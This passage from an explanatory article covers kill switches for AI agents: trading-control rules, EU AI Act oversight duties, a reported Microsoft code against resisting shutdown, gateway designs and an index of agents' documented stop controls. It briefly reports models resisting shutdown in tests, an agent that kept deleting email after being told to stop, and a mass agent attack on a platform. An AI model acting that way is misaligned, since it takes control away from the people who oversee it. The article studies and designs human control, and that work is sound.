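Share trading had rules on stopping automation long before AI agents existed. The US market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2010 and later enforced against Knight, requires brokers that send orders directly to exchanges to have automatic controls. These must reject an order before it reaches the exchange if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit or looks like a mistake. The rule does not explicitly require a kill switch. Its emphasis on checks before each order fits the arithmetic above, since a trading program can send thousands of orders before anyone reacts.

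The European Union's Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires firms that trade by algorithm to check orders before submitting them and to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange they use. A firm must also be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, was responsible for each order. Without that information, it could cancel all its orders but couldn't pick out those from one faulty algorithm.

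Cancelling unexecuted orders would not have undone the trades that Knight had already made.

The main European requirement for AI is Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight of high-risk systems. The people overseeing such a system must be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. The safe-state condition would rule out a button that leaves a database partly moved. The law's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the running of critical digital infrastructure and of water, gas and electricity supplies. An agent that restarts a company's web servers would often fall outside this list.

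These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

### Stopping an agent that doesn't cooperate

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models. The code would require them never to resist correction or shutdown, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). They would also have to treat any breach of the code as a failure, which is meant to keep them from breaking rules to finish a task.

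Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, adds that neither users nor the businesses that deploy the models could override the code's red lines. Models could not widen their own goals, and any agents they delegate work to would also have to obey shutdown instructions. Without that last rule, shutting down an agent that had delegated work to ten others would leave those ten running. The Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg describes a July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by roughly 700 OpenAI agents, too many to stop one at a time.

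The draft was open for comment for six weeks, and Microsoft intends to use the revised version to guide development from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, told Reuters that the company would train its models on it. Training can make a model more likely to accept shutdown, but can't guarantee it. Some models have resisted being shut down in tests, and Yue's agent kept deleting email outside a test after she told it to stop.

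A kill switch therefore has to work whether or not the agent cooperates. It is worth asking the agent to stop, since it may be able to leave things tidy, but the control that backs up the request should be in a system the agent can't change. For example, a company could make an agent send all its commands through a gateway, a separate program that checks and forwards them. An engineer who closes the gateway blocks every new command, including those from the agent's helpers, as long as there is no other route and no credential that works without the gateway. The gateway could also give each agent its own identity, so the engineer could stop one and leave the others working, much as the European trading rules require for algorithms.

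The agent should have no permission to reopen the gateway, and engineers need a way to close it that doesn't depend on the systems the agent manages. The same requirements apply to any program that restarts the agent automatically. If engineers can't stop that program, the agent may be running again within seconds, with new credentials.

### How many agents have a documented stop control?

The best available count is in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which examined public information about 30 widely used agents. It found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four others could run on their own but had no documented stop option: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n's agents. On some business platforms, operators could only stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment, and people hesitate to use a switch that disrupts so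 much.

A stop control also needs someone who can see what the agent is doing. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents gave a detailed record of their actions, and five let users watch important steps live. Two agents that operate web browsers, Perplexity's Comet and Browser Use, gave users no easy way to intervene between the instruction and the result. Six business platforms could run agents that start when an email arrives or a database changes and then work without human involvement.

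These counts are based on documentation and could be wrong in either direction. The researchers did not test any stop control, so some of the 20 may work badly, and the four may have controls that their developers never described publicly. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. AI Agent Index's *Further Details* dates the information to 31 December 2025, and several of these products have probably changed since.

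The index leaves out companies' internal tools and agents built for a single field, so it excludes most AI operations agents, including those Malik describes repairing Microsoft's network. A company that uses such an agent can test its kill switch directly. Engineers can give the agent a long, harmless job on a test system, such as creating and deleting thousands of empty files, and have it pass part of the work to a second agent. They then press the switch partway through and record when the last command arrives. An hour later, they can check whether anything has restarted.
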